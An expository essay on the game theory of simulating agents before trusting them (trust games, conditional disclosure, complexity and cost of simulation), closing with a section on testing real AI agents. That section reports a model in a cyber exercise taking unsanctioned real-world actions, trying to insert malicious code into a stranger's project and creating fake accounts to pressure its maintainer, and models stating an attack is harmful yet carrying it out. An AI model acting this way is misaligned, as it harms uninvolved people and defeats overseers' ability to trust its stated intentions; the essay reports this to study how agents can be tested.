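An obvious remedy is for Bob to show Alice only what she needs to see. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) examines when this is possible and what to do when it isn't. In its main example, one country proposes how to divide a disputed territory, and a rival can accept or go to war. The proposer doesn't know whether the rival's army is strong or weak. The rival also has a weak point in one of two places. The proposer would gain by attacking it if it knew which place, but it won't guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one.

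Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A strong rival wins with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and the proposer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival is strong. A strong rival expects 0.6 from war and a weak one expects 0.2. If the proposer offers 0.6, both types accept and it keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak rival accepts and a strong one fights, which gives the proposer 0.44 on average. The proposer therefore makes the lower offer, and 60 per cent of the time this leads to a war that wastes 0.2 in total.

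A strong rival could prevent the war by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover the weak point. The rival would get its offer of 0.6, which is what it expects from war, and then suffer an attack as well, so it keeps the inspectors out.

If a strong rival could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, limited disclosure would be enough. It would be willing to show its army, and the proposer could infer that any rival that refused was weak. Economists call this unravelling, because each type that discloses makes the remaining ones easier to identify. For Alice and Bob, the equivalent would be a robot whose code for dealing with Alice's money is separate from its trading method.

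Often the two can't be separated. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, gives the example of a neural network without distinct modules, whose owner may have to share all its parameters to prove anything about it. Even when the information is separable, the players may not want to disclose it. The earlier version takes an example from research on auctions, in which two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, whoever wins. Each firm knows only its own valuation, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, neither discloses its valuation, and a firm that values the prize at 0.8 expects a profit of 0.32. If both revealed their valuations and agreed that the firm with the higher one would win with a tiny bid, the same firm would expect almost 0.64. But a firm with a low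 valuation would gain by exaggerating it, so the agreement works only if the firms can verify each other's valuations.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure for such cases. The rival lets the inspectors in if and only if the proposer has already committed to make a fair offer and leave the weak point alone. If the agreed offer is 0.7 to a strong rival and 0.3 to a weak one, each type gets 0.1 more than before, and the proposer averages 0.46 instead of 0.44. More generally, they prove that players who can disclose information this way can reach any achievable outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others knew one another's secrets and tried to punish it.

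Their proof uses devices that, like Tennenholtz's program, cooperate only with the agreed devices and punish any others. Cooperating here includes disclosing the owner's information. They also give a version for computer programs, based on Oesterheld's program that occasionally cooperates without simulating. If these programs cooperate unconditionally 1 per cent of the time, a player who cheats against them can gain at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

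This solution needs more than Alice and Bob have in the simulation game, where Bob's robot can't inspect Alice. She would have to bind herself not to steal Bob's password or copy his method, and the robot would have to be able to check that she had. With such a commitment, the joint project would be safe under pure-strategy simulation too. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that present-day institutions and AI systems lack the necessary transparency and ability to commit, and they offer the result as an ideal to work towards.

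The order of disclosure is also a problem, because once one party shares its code, the other may be able to read the secrets in it before disclosing anything of its own. One suggested remedy is a secure box. Each agent puts a copy of itself inside, where the copies can inspect one another in full but can't act on the outside world. The copies then report only their resulting decisions, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out information that another agent has refused to disclose.

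A simpler version of the box might be enough for Alice and Bob. It would run his robot, including its random draws, and show her only whether the robot would Cooperate or Defect. In a trust game with a password at the end, this would be better than either kind of simulation. Alice would learn about the theft but not the password, and at a cost of $2,000 they could reach the same 17.6 and 20 as before.

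It also matters who decides what the box reports. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives an example in which a player gains by telling the truth selectively. The other player moves first and judges each option by its worst possible result. If the second player reveals nothing, the first moves right and the second gets 2. But if the second player truthfully commits to a particular reply to a move left, the first moves left and the second gets 3. Bob could steer Alice in the same way if he chose which facts about his robot to release. It would be safer for Alice to specify the question before Bob builds the robot, and for him to refuse only if the answer would expose something he needs to protect.

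## How hard it is to tell in advance whether simulation will help

Some games fit none of the classes covered so far. A game may combine trust with rivalry, for example, or let the robot detect Partial Trust some of the time. The only way left to tell whether simulation helps is to write down the payoffs, find the equilibria with and without simulation, and compare them. This is quick for a small game but may be infeasible on any computer for a large one.

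A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described as unsolved in late November 2026.

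### Pure-strategy simulation without ties

Kovařík and colleagues proved in 2023 that a computer can find every equilibrium under pure-strategy simulation in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table, if the payoffs are generic and simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly. Payoffs are generic if they behave like numbers drawn at random from a continuous range, so that no two are equal and no two ratios of gain to loss coincide.

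The search is fast because, as in the procedure for small games, each player mixes at most two options. Bob mixes his usual action with at most one deviation, because each deviation needs a different simulation rate to make him indifferent. When simulating lowers Alice's payoff only slightly, Bob rarely deviates, so whatever she plays without simulating must be a best response to his usual action, and without ties she has only one such response.

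This leaves few combinations to test. Each action belongs to at most one baseline (a pair of usual actions), and each baseline has at most two deviations worth considering. If each player has 1,000 actions, there are at most 2,000 combinations. Testing each one means checking about 2,000 alternative actions, or about four million checks in all. In an ordinary game of the same size, each player could mix any of about 2^1000 different sets of actions.

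Simulation is "cheap" here if it costs less than the first breakpoint, the lowest cost at which the set of equilibria changes abruptly. Above that cost, the procedure may miss some equilibria, but anyone can still verify the ones it finds.

Listing all the breakpoints can be impractical because there can be so many. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob each choose a café in Paris and gain only if they meet. For any group of cafés, the base game has an equilibrium in which both choose at random within that group. It remains an equilibrium when Alice can simulate Bob only if the cost of simulation is at least the value of information, meaning what she would gain on average by knowing his choice. Suppose two cafés are worth 20 and 30 to Alice. Bob goes to the first 60 per cent of the time, so she averages 12 without knowing his choice and would average 24 if she knew it. This equilibrium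 therefore returns when the cost reaches 12. Other groups generally have different breakpoints, and ten cafés form 1,013 groups of two or more. A designer who has one particular cost in mind doesn't need the whole list.

Ties are a more common obstacle. They arise whenever a player can end a game early, because several cells of the table then describe the same outcome. In the trust game, for example, Walking Out gives 0, 0 whatever the robot does. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the trust game, although the game's simulation equilibrium has the form that the theorem predicts.

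### How ties can make the problem hard

With ties, finding the equilibria of a simulation game can be as hard as finding those of any game at all. To prove this, Kovařík and colleagues hide an arbitrary game G, with payoffs between 0 and 1, inside a trust game:

| | Bob Cooperates | Bob Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Trusts | 3, −1 | they play G |
| Alice Walks Out | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |

If simulation costs less than 1/3, Bob occasionally Defects and Alice occasionally Trusts blindly in every simulation equilibrium. They therefore sometimes play G, and must play an equilibrium of it when they do. Any fast method for finding simulation equilibria would thus also find equilibria of G quickly, however complicated G is. Finding simulation equilibria can't be harder than solving an ordinary game, because pure-strategy simulation adds only one row to the table, and any software that solves ordinary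 games can solve the result.

Deciding whether simulation helps is also hard in general. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game G has an equilibrium that gives Alice more than some amount x. Kovařík and colleagues build a larger game in which the players first vote on whether to play G. Without simulation, Alice can't see Bob's vote, so voting for G is always best for him. She then has to agree, and they play G.

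The players also play rock-paper-scissors, with stakes high enough that Alice always simulates. If simulating costs 2, for instance, a win is worth 3 to her. She will see Bob's vote and follow it, so he votes against G, because the alternative gives him more than any outcome of G could. The payoffs leave Alice with exactly x. The outcome with simulation is therefore at least as good for both players as every equilibrium without it if and only if no equilibrium of G gives Alice more than x. This makes the question co-NP-hard, meaning that the same question with "yes" and "no" exchanged is NP-hard. A fast general method for it would still prove that P equals NP.

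### From infinitely many robots to a finite table

Under mixed-strategy simulation, Bob can choose any cooperation rate from 0 to 100 per cent, so a complete table would have infinitely many columns. Kovařík and colleagues show that a finite number of columns is enough. They divide Bob's possible robots into regions according to Alice's best response, and keep only the corners of those regions.

In the partial-trust game, the regions are the three ranges of cooperation rates found earlier, which meet at 15/17 and 5/7. A robot that Cooperates 80 per cent of the time lies inside the middle range, where Partial Trust is best. Instead of sending that robot, Bob could send the 15/17 robot with probability 0.51 and the 5/7 robot with probability 0.49. The overall cooperation rate is still 80 per cent, so nothing changes if Alice doesn't simulate. If she does, she averages 3 before subtracting the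 simulation cost, the same as against the original robot. But Bob's average rises from 13 to 22, because Alice responds to the 15/17 robot with Full Trust.

The same replacement works in any finite game. Every robot in a region is an average of the robots at its corners, and the response that is best throughout the region is still best at each corner. So each of Alice's options gives her the same payoff as before. Bob gets at least as much as before, since any ties at the corners go in his favour.

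To build the table for a game in which Bob has two actions:

1. **Find the switching points.** Write Alice's expected payoff from each response as a function of the robot's cooperation rate, and find the rates at which her best response changes. Here they are 15/17 and 5/7.
2. **Make a column for each corner.** The corners are the switching points and the two extremes, 0 and 1.
3. **Remove any robot that is never better for Bob than another one.** The fully honest robot earns him less than the 15/17 robot, except when Alice Walks Out and both earn nothing, so it can go.
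4. **Add the Simulate row.** In each column, enter the payoffs from Alice's best response, breaking ties in Bob's favour, and subtract the cost from her payoff.

At a cost of $2,000 this gives:

| | Cooperates 15/17 of the time | Cooperates 5/7 of the time | Always Defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Trust | 5.9, 29.4 | −14.3, 42.9 | −100, 100 |
| Partial Trust | 5.9, 11.8 | 0, 14.3 | −25, 25 |
| Walk Out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
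| Simulate | 3.9, 29.4 | −2, 14.3 | −2, 0 |

Anyone can now solve this like an ordinary game. Doing so gives the equilibrium payoffs of 3.4 and 17.2 found earlier, as well as the outcome in which Alice always Walks Out.

If Bob has three actions, his robots form a triangle instead of a line, and Alice's best responses divide it into polygons. In rock-paper-scissors, these polygons have seven distinct corners. Three are the robots that always play one move, and one is Uniform-bot. The other three each mix two moves in a ratio of two to one. For example, one plays Rock 2/3 of the time and Scissors 1/3, so Paper and Rock are equally good against it.

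The number of corners can grow quickly. Kovařík and colleagues give a bound on the size of the table that is exponential in the number of Bob's actions. If Alice has m responses and Bob has n actions, each region has at most m + n − 1 boundaries, and each corner is a point where n − 1 of them meet. If both have ten options, a region can have up to 92,378 corners. If Alice has only three and Bob still has ten, the limit falls to 220, so a game may be manageable when Alice has few responses, even if Bob has many actions.

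### Why mixed-strategy simulation has no quick general test

Kovařík and colleagues also prove that it is hard to decide whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is strictly better than every equilibrium of the base game. They state the result for five meanings of "better": for both players, for Alice, for Bob, for the worse-off player, or by a combined measure such as the sum of payoffs.

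The proof starts from a network problem already known to be NP-hard. Given a list of buyers, a list of sellers, and a record of which buyers know which sellers, the problem is to decide whether there are k buyers who all know the same k sellers. Graph theorists call such a group a complete bipartite subgraph.

Kovařík and colleagues turn the network into a game. Alice names a buyer and Bob names a seller, and each gets 1 if the two know each other and 0 otherwise. Two further options restrict what they can do:

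- **Guessing.** Either player can try to guess the name the other will give. A correct guess wins k and costs the other player k.
- **Opting Out.** A player who Opts Out gets 1 if the other stays in, and the other loses 1. If both Opt Out, both get 0.

If Alice names any buyer with a probability above 1/k, Bob can expect more than 1 by guessing that buyer, so she has to spread her choice over at least k buyers. Bob likewise has to spread his over at least k sellers. Since either could get 1 by Opting Out, they will keep naming people only if every buyer she might name knows every seller he might name. The game therefore has an equilibrium in which each player gets 1 if the network contains k buyers who all know the same k sellers. Otherwise, the only equilibrium is for both to Opt Out and get 0.

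The full game also contains two identical trust games, and the players get nothing unless they both choose the same one of the three games. In these trust games, each player gets 1 if Alice trusts an honest robot, but Alice gets the same 1 if she Walks Out. She will therefore Walk Out on a robot with any chance of Defecting, so Bob can't gain by making his robot a little less honest.

Without simulation, both trust games end in distrust and pay nothing. With it, Bob can toss a coin to decide which trust game to send an honest robot to, and Alice can simulate the robot to find out where to go. She gets 1 − c and he gets 1. If the network contains the group, the players could already get 1 each, so simulation doesn't help. If it doesn't, simulation improves on 0 by all five measures. Anyone who could quickly tell whether simulation helps could therefore quickly solve the network problem. (Two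 sentences in the published proof have this the wrong way round, saying that simulation helps when the group exists. Strictly, the argument shows that the question is co-NP-hard, not NP-hard as the theorem states. Either way, there is no fast general method unless P equals NP.)

### What this means for games of ordinary size

These results concern the worst case and how fast the work grows as games get larger, so small games can still be solved. The four-by-three table above allows only 105 combinations of actions that the players might mix, and a computer can try them all quickly. But unless P equals NP, no short checklist can give the right answer for every game. Kovařík and colleagues therefore look for classes of games in which the effect of simulation is predictable.

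A game with many actions can still be easy to analyze. In the joint project game, Bob has 456,976 possible passwords, but they are all alike, so one argument covers every password. A more irregular game with only thirty actions on each side could be much harder.

Checking a proposed simulation equilibrium is also easier than finding one. Under mixed-strategy simulation, a computer can find Bob's best robot within each region by linear programming, a standard and fast method, without listing the corners. It is harder to show that the base game has no equilibrium that is just as good. The 2023 paper concludes that for generic payoffs one can quickly determine whether simulation is beneficial, but its fast procedure finds only the equilibria of the simulation game. A designer who knows how the players behave now can avoid this problem by comparing the new equilibrium only with that behaviour.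 If Alice currently refuses every deal, payoffs of 3.4 and 17.2 are an improvement, whatever other equilibria the base game may have.

Planning can be hard even when the opponent is predictable. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) study repeated games in which the planner knows the opponent's learning rule completely. They prove that unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can always come close to the best sequence of actions. The difficulty arises when the players' interests are partly opposed and partly shared. In zero-sum games, they find efficient plans that secure the main gains against a common family of learners.

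Kovařík and colleagues leave open two questions about mixed-strategy simulation. The first is exactly how hard it is to find a simulation equilibrium for an arbitrary simulation cost. They show only that finding all the equilibria is at least as hard as in the base game, because every equilibrium of the base game is still an equilibrium when simulation is available. The second is whether generic payoffs make the problem easier, as they do under pure-strategy simulation. The games in the hardness proof have many tied payoffs, so a fast method for games without ties may still exist.

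## Setting the cost of simulation

A designer who can't predict all of simulation's effects on a game may still be able to change its cost. The cost can determine whether simulation helps, and the lowest cost isn't always the best. The trust game under pure-strategy simulation is the easiest place to start.

### From free simulation to unaffordable simulation

By the earlier calculation, the robot Defects with probability c/100, so Alice's average payoff is 20 − 120 × c/100, or 20 − 1.2c. She simulates 80 per cent of the time whatever the cost, because that rate only has to keep Bob indifferent, and he doesn't pay for the simulation. The simulation equilibrium therefore changes with the cost as follows:

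| Simulation cost | How often the robot Defects | How often Alice simulates | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (she is paid $1,000) | never | always | 21 | 20 |
| 0 | never | at least 80% | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 2% | 80% | 17.6 | 20 |
| 5 | 5% | 80% | 14 | 20 |
| 10 | 10% | 80% | 8 | 20 |
| 15 | 15% | 80% | 2 | 20 |
| 20 | (no simulation equilibrium) | never | 0 | 0 |

Alice loses $1.20 for each extra dollar that a simulation costs. Of this, 80 cents is fees, since she simulates four times in five. The other 40 cents is lost profit, because Bob's robot defects more often and each defection destroys a deal that would have earned the two of them $40,000.

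Alice's payoff reaches zero when c is about 16.7, and above that she would rather Walk Out. In any trust game of this form, if she gains g from an honest robot and loses l to a dishonest one, she stops simulating when the cost reaches gl/(g + l). This limit rises with the amount she could lose but always stays below g. For example, if a dishonest robot could take only $20,000 from her, she would stop simulating at a cost of $10,000.

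The cost also affects how easily distrust can persist. In an equilibrium where Alice always Walks Out, the robot can Cooperate at most 10 per cent of the time when simulation costs $2,000, and at most 50 per cent when it costs $10,000. If simulation is free, the robot must never Cooperate, and the equilibrium is still fragile because Alice would do better to simulate if she thought there was any chance that Bob would send an honest robot by mistake.

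If someone pays Alice to simulate, distrust disappears. Simulating is then her best option whatever Bob does, so he chooses his robot knowing that she will see its action, just as if he had openly committed to it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the same happens in every game. They also show that Alice never simulates if the cost exceeds the difference between her highest payoff in the table and the payoff she can guarantee herself. In the trust game that difference is 20, but she already stops simulating once the cost exceeds 16.7.

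### Why cheaper simulation is not used more often

If the price of simulation fell from $10,000 to $2,000, Alice would still simulate 80 per cent of the time in equilibrium, but Bob's robot would Defect 2 per cent of the time instead of 10.

Kovařík and colleagues show that this pattern is general. Every game has a finite number of breakpoints in the simulation cost, and between neighbouring breakpoints each equilibrium continues with Alice's strategy unchanged while Bob's changes linearly with the cost. This is because each player's strategy has to keep the other indifferent. Raising the cost doesn't change Bob's payoffs, so Alice's strategy can stay the same. But it lowers Alice's payoff from simulating by the amount of the increase, so Bob's strategy has to change in proportion to keep her indifferent.

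A platform that cuts the price of simulation should therefore judge the result by the number of dishonest robots, not the number of simulations. To make Alice simulate less often without increasing theft, it would have to make stealing less profitable for Bob.

All this assumes that each player has adjusted to the other. Suppose the price of simulation rises from $2,000 to $5,000 and Bob's robots keep Defecting 2 per cent of the time. Simulation now saves Alice less than it costs, so she should stop. Bob then gains by Defecting more often, and once he Defects more than 5 per cent of the time, she should start again. In the short run, a higher price may well reduce the use of simulation, as it would for most products.

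The change at a breakpoint can be sudden. In the trust game, Alice's simulation rate drops from 80 per cent to zero when the cost passes 16.7. In the commitment game, where the option to simulate can hurt Alice, the corresponding breakpoint is 2/3 by direct calculation. Above it, both equilibria that hurt her disappear and she is sure of her original payoff of 2. She would therefore want a high simulation cost in that game, but the lowest possible cost in the trust game.

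### A game that needs a middling cost

In some games, both players do best when simulation is neither free nor prohibitively expensive. Kovařík and colleagues construct an example by combining the guessing game and the joint project. Either player can stay out, in which case both get 0. If both take part, Bob chooses which of two games they play:

- **Unfair guessing.** The range of numbers is now enormous, and the loser pays the winner 150 instead of 1.
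- **Joint project.** As before, each earns 100 if Alice leaves Bob's password alone. If she guesses it, she ends up with 200 and he ends up slightly below 0.

Without simulation, Alice has almost no chance of guessing either the number or the password. If she takes part, Bob prefers the guessing game, which gives him 150 instead of 100. She expects this and stays out, so both get 0. If simulation is free, she would win the guessing game and also steal the password in the joint project, so Bob stays out and both again get 0.

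Now suppose that simulation costs 101. Alice would gain only 100 by stealing the password, so she wouldn't simulate for that alone. But in the guessing game, simulation turns a loss of 150 into a gain of 150, so she would still simulate to defend herself.

Bob can't choose the joint project every time, because Alice would then never simulate and he would switch to the guessing game. If he chooses the guessing game with probability q, simulating gains her 100(1 − q) + 300q before the cost c, so she is indifferent when q = (c − 100)/200. At c = 101, q is 1/200. (The paper prints 1/400, which doesn't match its payoffs.) Bob is indifferent when she simulates a quarter of the time. The guessing game then earns him 0.75 × 150 − 0.25 × 150 = 75, about the same as the joint project.

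Alice averages 98.75. Bob gets less than the full 100 because Alice steals his share whenever she pays for a simulation and finds that he has chosen the joint project.

The same calculation gives the best equilibrium at other costs:

| Simulation cost | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 101 | 98.75 | 75 |
| 150 | 37.5 | 75 |
| above 180 | 0 | 0 |

If simulation costs less than 100, Bob can't make a profit, because Alice would simulate every time if he always took part. Both players gain when the cost is between 100 and 180, and Alice would like it to be as close to 100 as possible.

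Kovařík and colleagues point out that Bob would also benefit if the guessing game were riskier for him. If he lost 450 instead of 150 on a correct guess, Alice would need to simulate only 10 per cent of the time to keep him from choosing the game. She would then rob him less often, raising his payoff to 90.

To set such a price, a designer would need to know roughly what Alice could gain by misusing the simulation and what she could lose without it. Bob would also have to believe that Alice really had to pay it. If he suspected that she had a private tool that could simulate him for 90, he would no longer take part reliably. A platform's fee is therefore useful only if she can't get the same information more cheaply elsewhere. Kovařík and colleagues leave the question of how to choose the right cost for a given game to future work.

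### Who can change the cost

Kovařík and colleagues (2025) treat the cost as outside both players' control, but note that Bob in particular may have some influence over it. If he and Alice are adversaries, he can withhold information about the robot or make its design hard to follow. If he wants her trust, he can make the robot easier to understand or pay part of the cost.

In the trust game, Bob has little reason to make simulation as cheap as possible. His payoff is $20,000 at any cost between zero and $16,700, while Alice's falls from $20,000 to zero as the cost rises. At a cost of $16,000, he would get $20,000 and she would get only $800. His one reason to lower the cost is that distrust is harder to sustain when simulation is cheap.

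Bob has a much stronger reason to help if the cost is above the limit. If simulation costs $20,000 and he offers to refund $4,000 whenever Alice simulates, she faces a cost of $16,000 and averages $800. Bob pays the refund 80 per cent of the time, which leaves him with an average of $16,800. Without the refund, both would get nothing.

If refunding part of the cost helps, Bob might consider paying Alice more than the full cost. When simulation costs the usual $2,000, he could give her $2,100 each time she simulates. She would then always simulate, he would always Cooperate, and there would be no equilibrium in which she Walks Out. He would be left with 17.9, and the $2,100 might be a reasonable price for getting rid of distrust.

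Kovařík and colleagues doubt that this would work in practice, because Alice would be tempted to do a less thorough analysis and keep some of the money. If Bob can't tell a careful test from a quick glance, she gets the $2,100 for either, but the careful test costs her $2,000 more. If she believes that he always Cooperates, she will expect the test to find nothing and skip it, and he can then start to steal. In equilibrium his robot Defects 2 per cent of the time and she tests it carefully 80 per cent of the time. These are the same rates as without the payment, which only moves $2,100 from Bob to Alice.

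It would be better to pay her for what she finds. Suppose Bob deposits $100,000 with a neutral party, and Alice receives it if she can prove that his robot was going to Defect. This arrangement isn't in either paper, but its effects follow from the same two equations:

- Catching a dishonest robot is now worth 200 to Alice instead of 100, so she is indifferent when the robot Defects 1 per cent of the time.
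- Being caught now costs Bob 120 compared with cooperating, instead of 20, so she needs to simulate only 40 per cent of the time.

Alice's payoff rises from 17.6 to 18.8, and Bob still gets 20. Distrust isn't stable either, because a robot that was certain to steal would earn her $98,000 after the cost of simulating it. But this works only if the neutral party can check her evidence and she can't fake it.

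### Whether commitment survives a small cost or a small error

Economists have argued since the 1990s about whether a leader's commitment is worth anything if the follower sees it imperfectly or has to pay to see it. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, use a simple game that shows what the argument is about. The leader corresponds to Bob and the follower to Alice. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first:

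| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower's best response is always to match the leader. If the follower can see the leader's move, the leader plays S and gets 4.80. If the follower can't see it, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so both play C and the leader gets 3.20. The ability to commit is therefore worth 1.60 to the leader.

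Bagwell considered a follower who sees a signal of the leader's move that is occasionally wrong. If the follower is certain that the leader has played S, it treats a signal of C as an error and plays S anyway. But if the follower plays S whatever the signal, the leader does better to switch to C. However small the chance of error, the only equilibrium without randomisation is for both to play C, and the whole value of commitment is lost.

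Van Damme and Hurkens replied in 1997 that there was no good reason to exclude randomisation. According to Huck and Müller, they proved that under certain regularity conditions every game of this kind has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome approaches that of perfect observation as errors become rare. With a 1 per cent error rate in the game above, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. The follower always plays S after an S signal and plays S 49 per cent of the time after a C signal. The follower can't dismiss a C signal, because it is as likely to be correct as to be an error. The leader averages 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation.

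Várdy's 2004 results on observation costs, described earlier, show the same division between equilibria with and without randomisation. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer add that the timing of the follower's decision whether to look, before or after the leader moves, makes no strategic difference, provided that the leader doesn't see the decision. Alice could therefore make her decision about simulating before Bob has built his robot, as long as she kept it secret.

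The simulation equilibrium of the trust game can also withstand some error. Suppose that a simulation costing $2,000 gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability, whichever robot Bob has sent. Solving the same two equations with errors included gives:

| Error rate | How often the robot Defects | How often Alice simulates | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 80% | 17.6 | 20 |
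| 1% | 2.2% | 81% | 17.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% | 4.3% | 91% | 14.8 | 18.2 |

Errors now hurt Bob too, because Alice sometimes rejects an honest robot. If the error rate is above one in six, even simulating the robot every time no longer deters theft, because too many dishonest robots pass the test and too many honest ones fail.

In practice, Alice can also choose how carefully to look. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies a contest in which the second player can pay for a more or less precise signal of the first player's action. This contest always has a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment, and the first player earns more in it than in the standard contest with free and perfect observation. By contrast, in the contests of Morgan and Várdy, the second player must either pay for a perfect view or see nothing, and even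 a tiny cost makes commitment worthless. The option to look less carefully, which made it hard for Bob to subsidise simulation, therefore doesn't always undermine commitment.

### Laboratory tests with people

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. They divided the students into three groups of 40, with error rates of 0, 1 and 10 per cent. Each student kept the role of leader or follower for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. The students drew numbered chips from an urn to create the errors. The follower saw the signal written on a sealed envelope containing the leader's true move, and could open it only after choosing a reply. Another 22 students played ten rounds with an error rate of 10 per cent.

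If Bagwell's equilibrium described what people do, leaders would have learned to play C whenever there were errors. Most of them learned the opposite:

| Error rate | Leaders who played S in the first round | Leaders who played S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Followers mostly treated the signal as accurate. In the games with errors, they answered an S signal with C only 16 times out of 212. Leaders discovered this and took advantage of it. The group without errors did no better than the others, and Huck and Müller suspect that its members got bored with such a simple game and began to vary their moves.

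The final rounds also roughly fit van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium, in which leaders play S 99 or 90 per cent of the time. This evidence is weak because the groups were small and few followers saw a C signal in the later rounds. The evidence against Bagwell's prediction is much stronger. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, a later experiment by Müller also found that leaders keep their advantage when errors are rare.

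These followers got their signals free, whereas Alice has to pay to simulate. Her situation is closer to Morgan and Várdy's 2004 experiment, where the leader's advantage survived low observation costs but not high ones. This result broadly fits the trust game, where simulation supports cooperation only up to a certain cost. It also fits the theoretical finding in *The Fragility of Commitment* that commitment regains its value when players are prone to error.

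In a third group of experiments, whether the follower sees the leader's move is random, and the leader knows only the probability. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that leaders' gains from moving first rose or stayed the same as this probability increased, roughly as theory predicts. Commitment can have value here even if the follower learns nothing new by looking, because the follower doesn't choose whether to look.

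A platform could use the same method in the trust game by simulating Bob's robot in a random 81 per cent of deals, showing Alice the result and charging her the cost. If she Trusts in the remaining deals, an honest robot earns Bob 20 and a dishonest one 19. If she Walks Out in them, an honest robot earns him 16.2 and a dishonest one nothing. Bob does better by Cooperating in both cases, so he always does, and Alice can safely Trust in every deal. At a cost of $2,000 she averages 18.4, compared with 17.6 when she decides for herself whether to simulate. Even at $20,000, where she would never simulate voluntarily, she averages 3.8 and Bob gets 20.

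The platform would have to keep paying for tests that never caught anyone. If it could quietly skip some of them and keep the fee, it would face the same temptation as Alice.

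## Checking whether a real AI agent can be simulated in this way

The theory assumes that Alice's test is accurate and that the robot can't tell the test from the real interaction. It also assumes that the robot she tests is the one she will deal with, and that Bob chose it knowing she might test it. None of these assumptions holds fully for real AI agents, but the simulation equilibrium is much more sensitive to some failures than to others.

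### What simulating an agent involves

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, came close to Alice's kind of simulation in 2026. In July it had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network but could reach the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

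In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the attack. They started from a summary of the model's earlier work, written just before it submitted the malicious code, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A second AI system made up the reply to each of the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet. Alice could test Bob's robot in the same way, by giving it an invented client with invented money.

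They also tried simply asking the model. They added to the summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once there were about four, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when they let it continue its task, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with all 16. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Alice therefore can't save her $2,000 by asking the robot what it would do.

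### Exact actions, probabilities or samples

A language model works out a probability for each possible next word and draws one at random. If Alice had the model's files and random numbers, and used identical software and hardware, she could in principle reproduce the draw, which would be pure-strategy simulation. A customer who reaches the model over the internet has none of these things. She can't always switch the randomness off either, since the OpenAI reasoning models that Chen (2026) tested in *Trust Between AI Agents* ignore the temperature setting that normally controls it. In a long task, the model's actions also depend on the replies it gets, and somebody has to invent those replies in a simulation.

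So Alice will usually get samples rather than the exact action or the exact probabilities. In one experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A single run would probably have shown no attack. Even 25 samples leave the true attack rate very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 31 per cent.

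Kovařík and colleagues leave tests based on several random samples to future work, but standard statistics show how many Alice would need. To tell a robot that Defects with probability p₀ from one that Defects with probability p₁, with a 5 per cent chance of error each way, she needs roughly

n = [1.645 · (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

In the game with Partial Trust, Bob's usual robot Defects 11.8 per cent of the time. Separating it from other robots takes:

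| The other robot Defects | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| always | 2 |
| 28.6% of the time | about 60 |
| 15% of the time | about 1,200 |

(The formula doesn't suit the first row, but the answer is easy to see. A robot that always Defects will do so twice in a row, while the usual robot does so only 1.4 per cent of the time.)

Exposing a pure defector is therefore cheap, but the partial-trust equilibrium also requires Alice to notice small changes. She should drop from Full to Partial Trust as soon as the robot Cooperates less than 88.2 per cent of the time. If Bob sent a robot that Cooperates 85 per cent of the time and she mistakenly gave it Full Trust, he would average 32 instead of 29.4. At $10 a run, the 1,200 runs needed to catch him reliably would cost $12,000, but this equilibrium disappears when simulation costs more than about $4,760.

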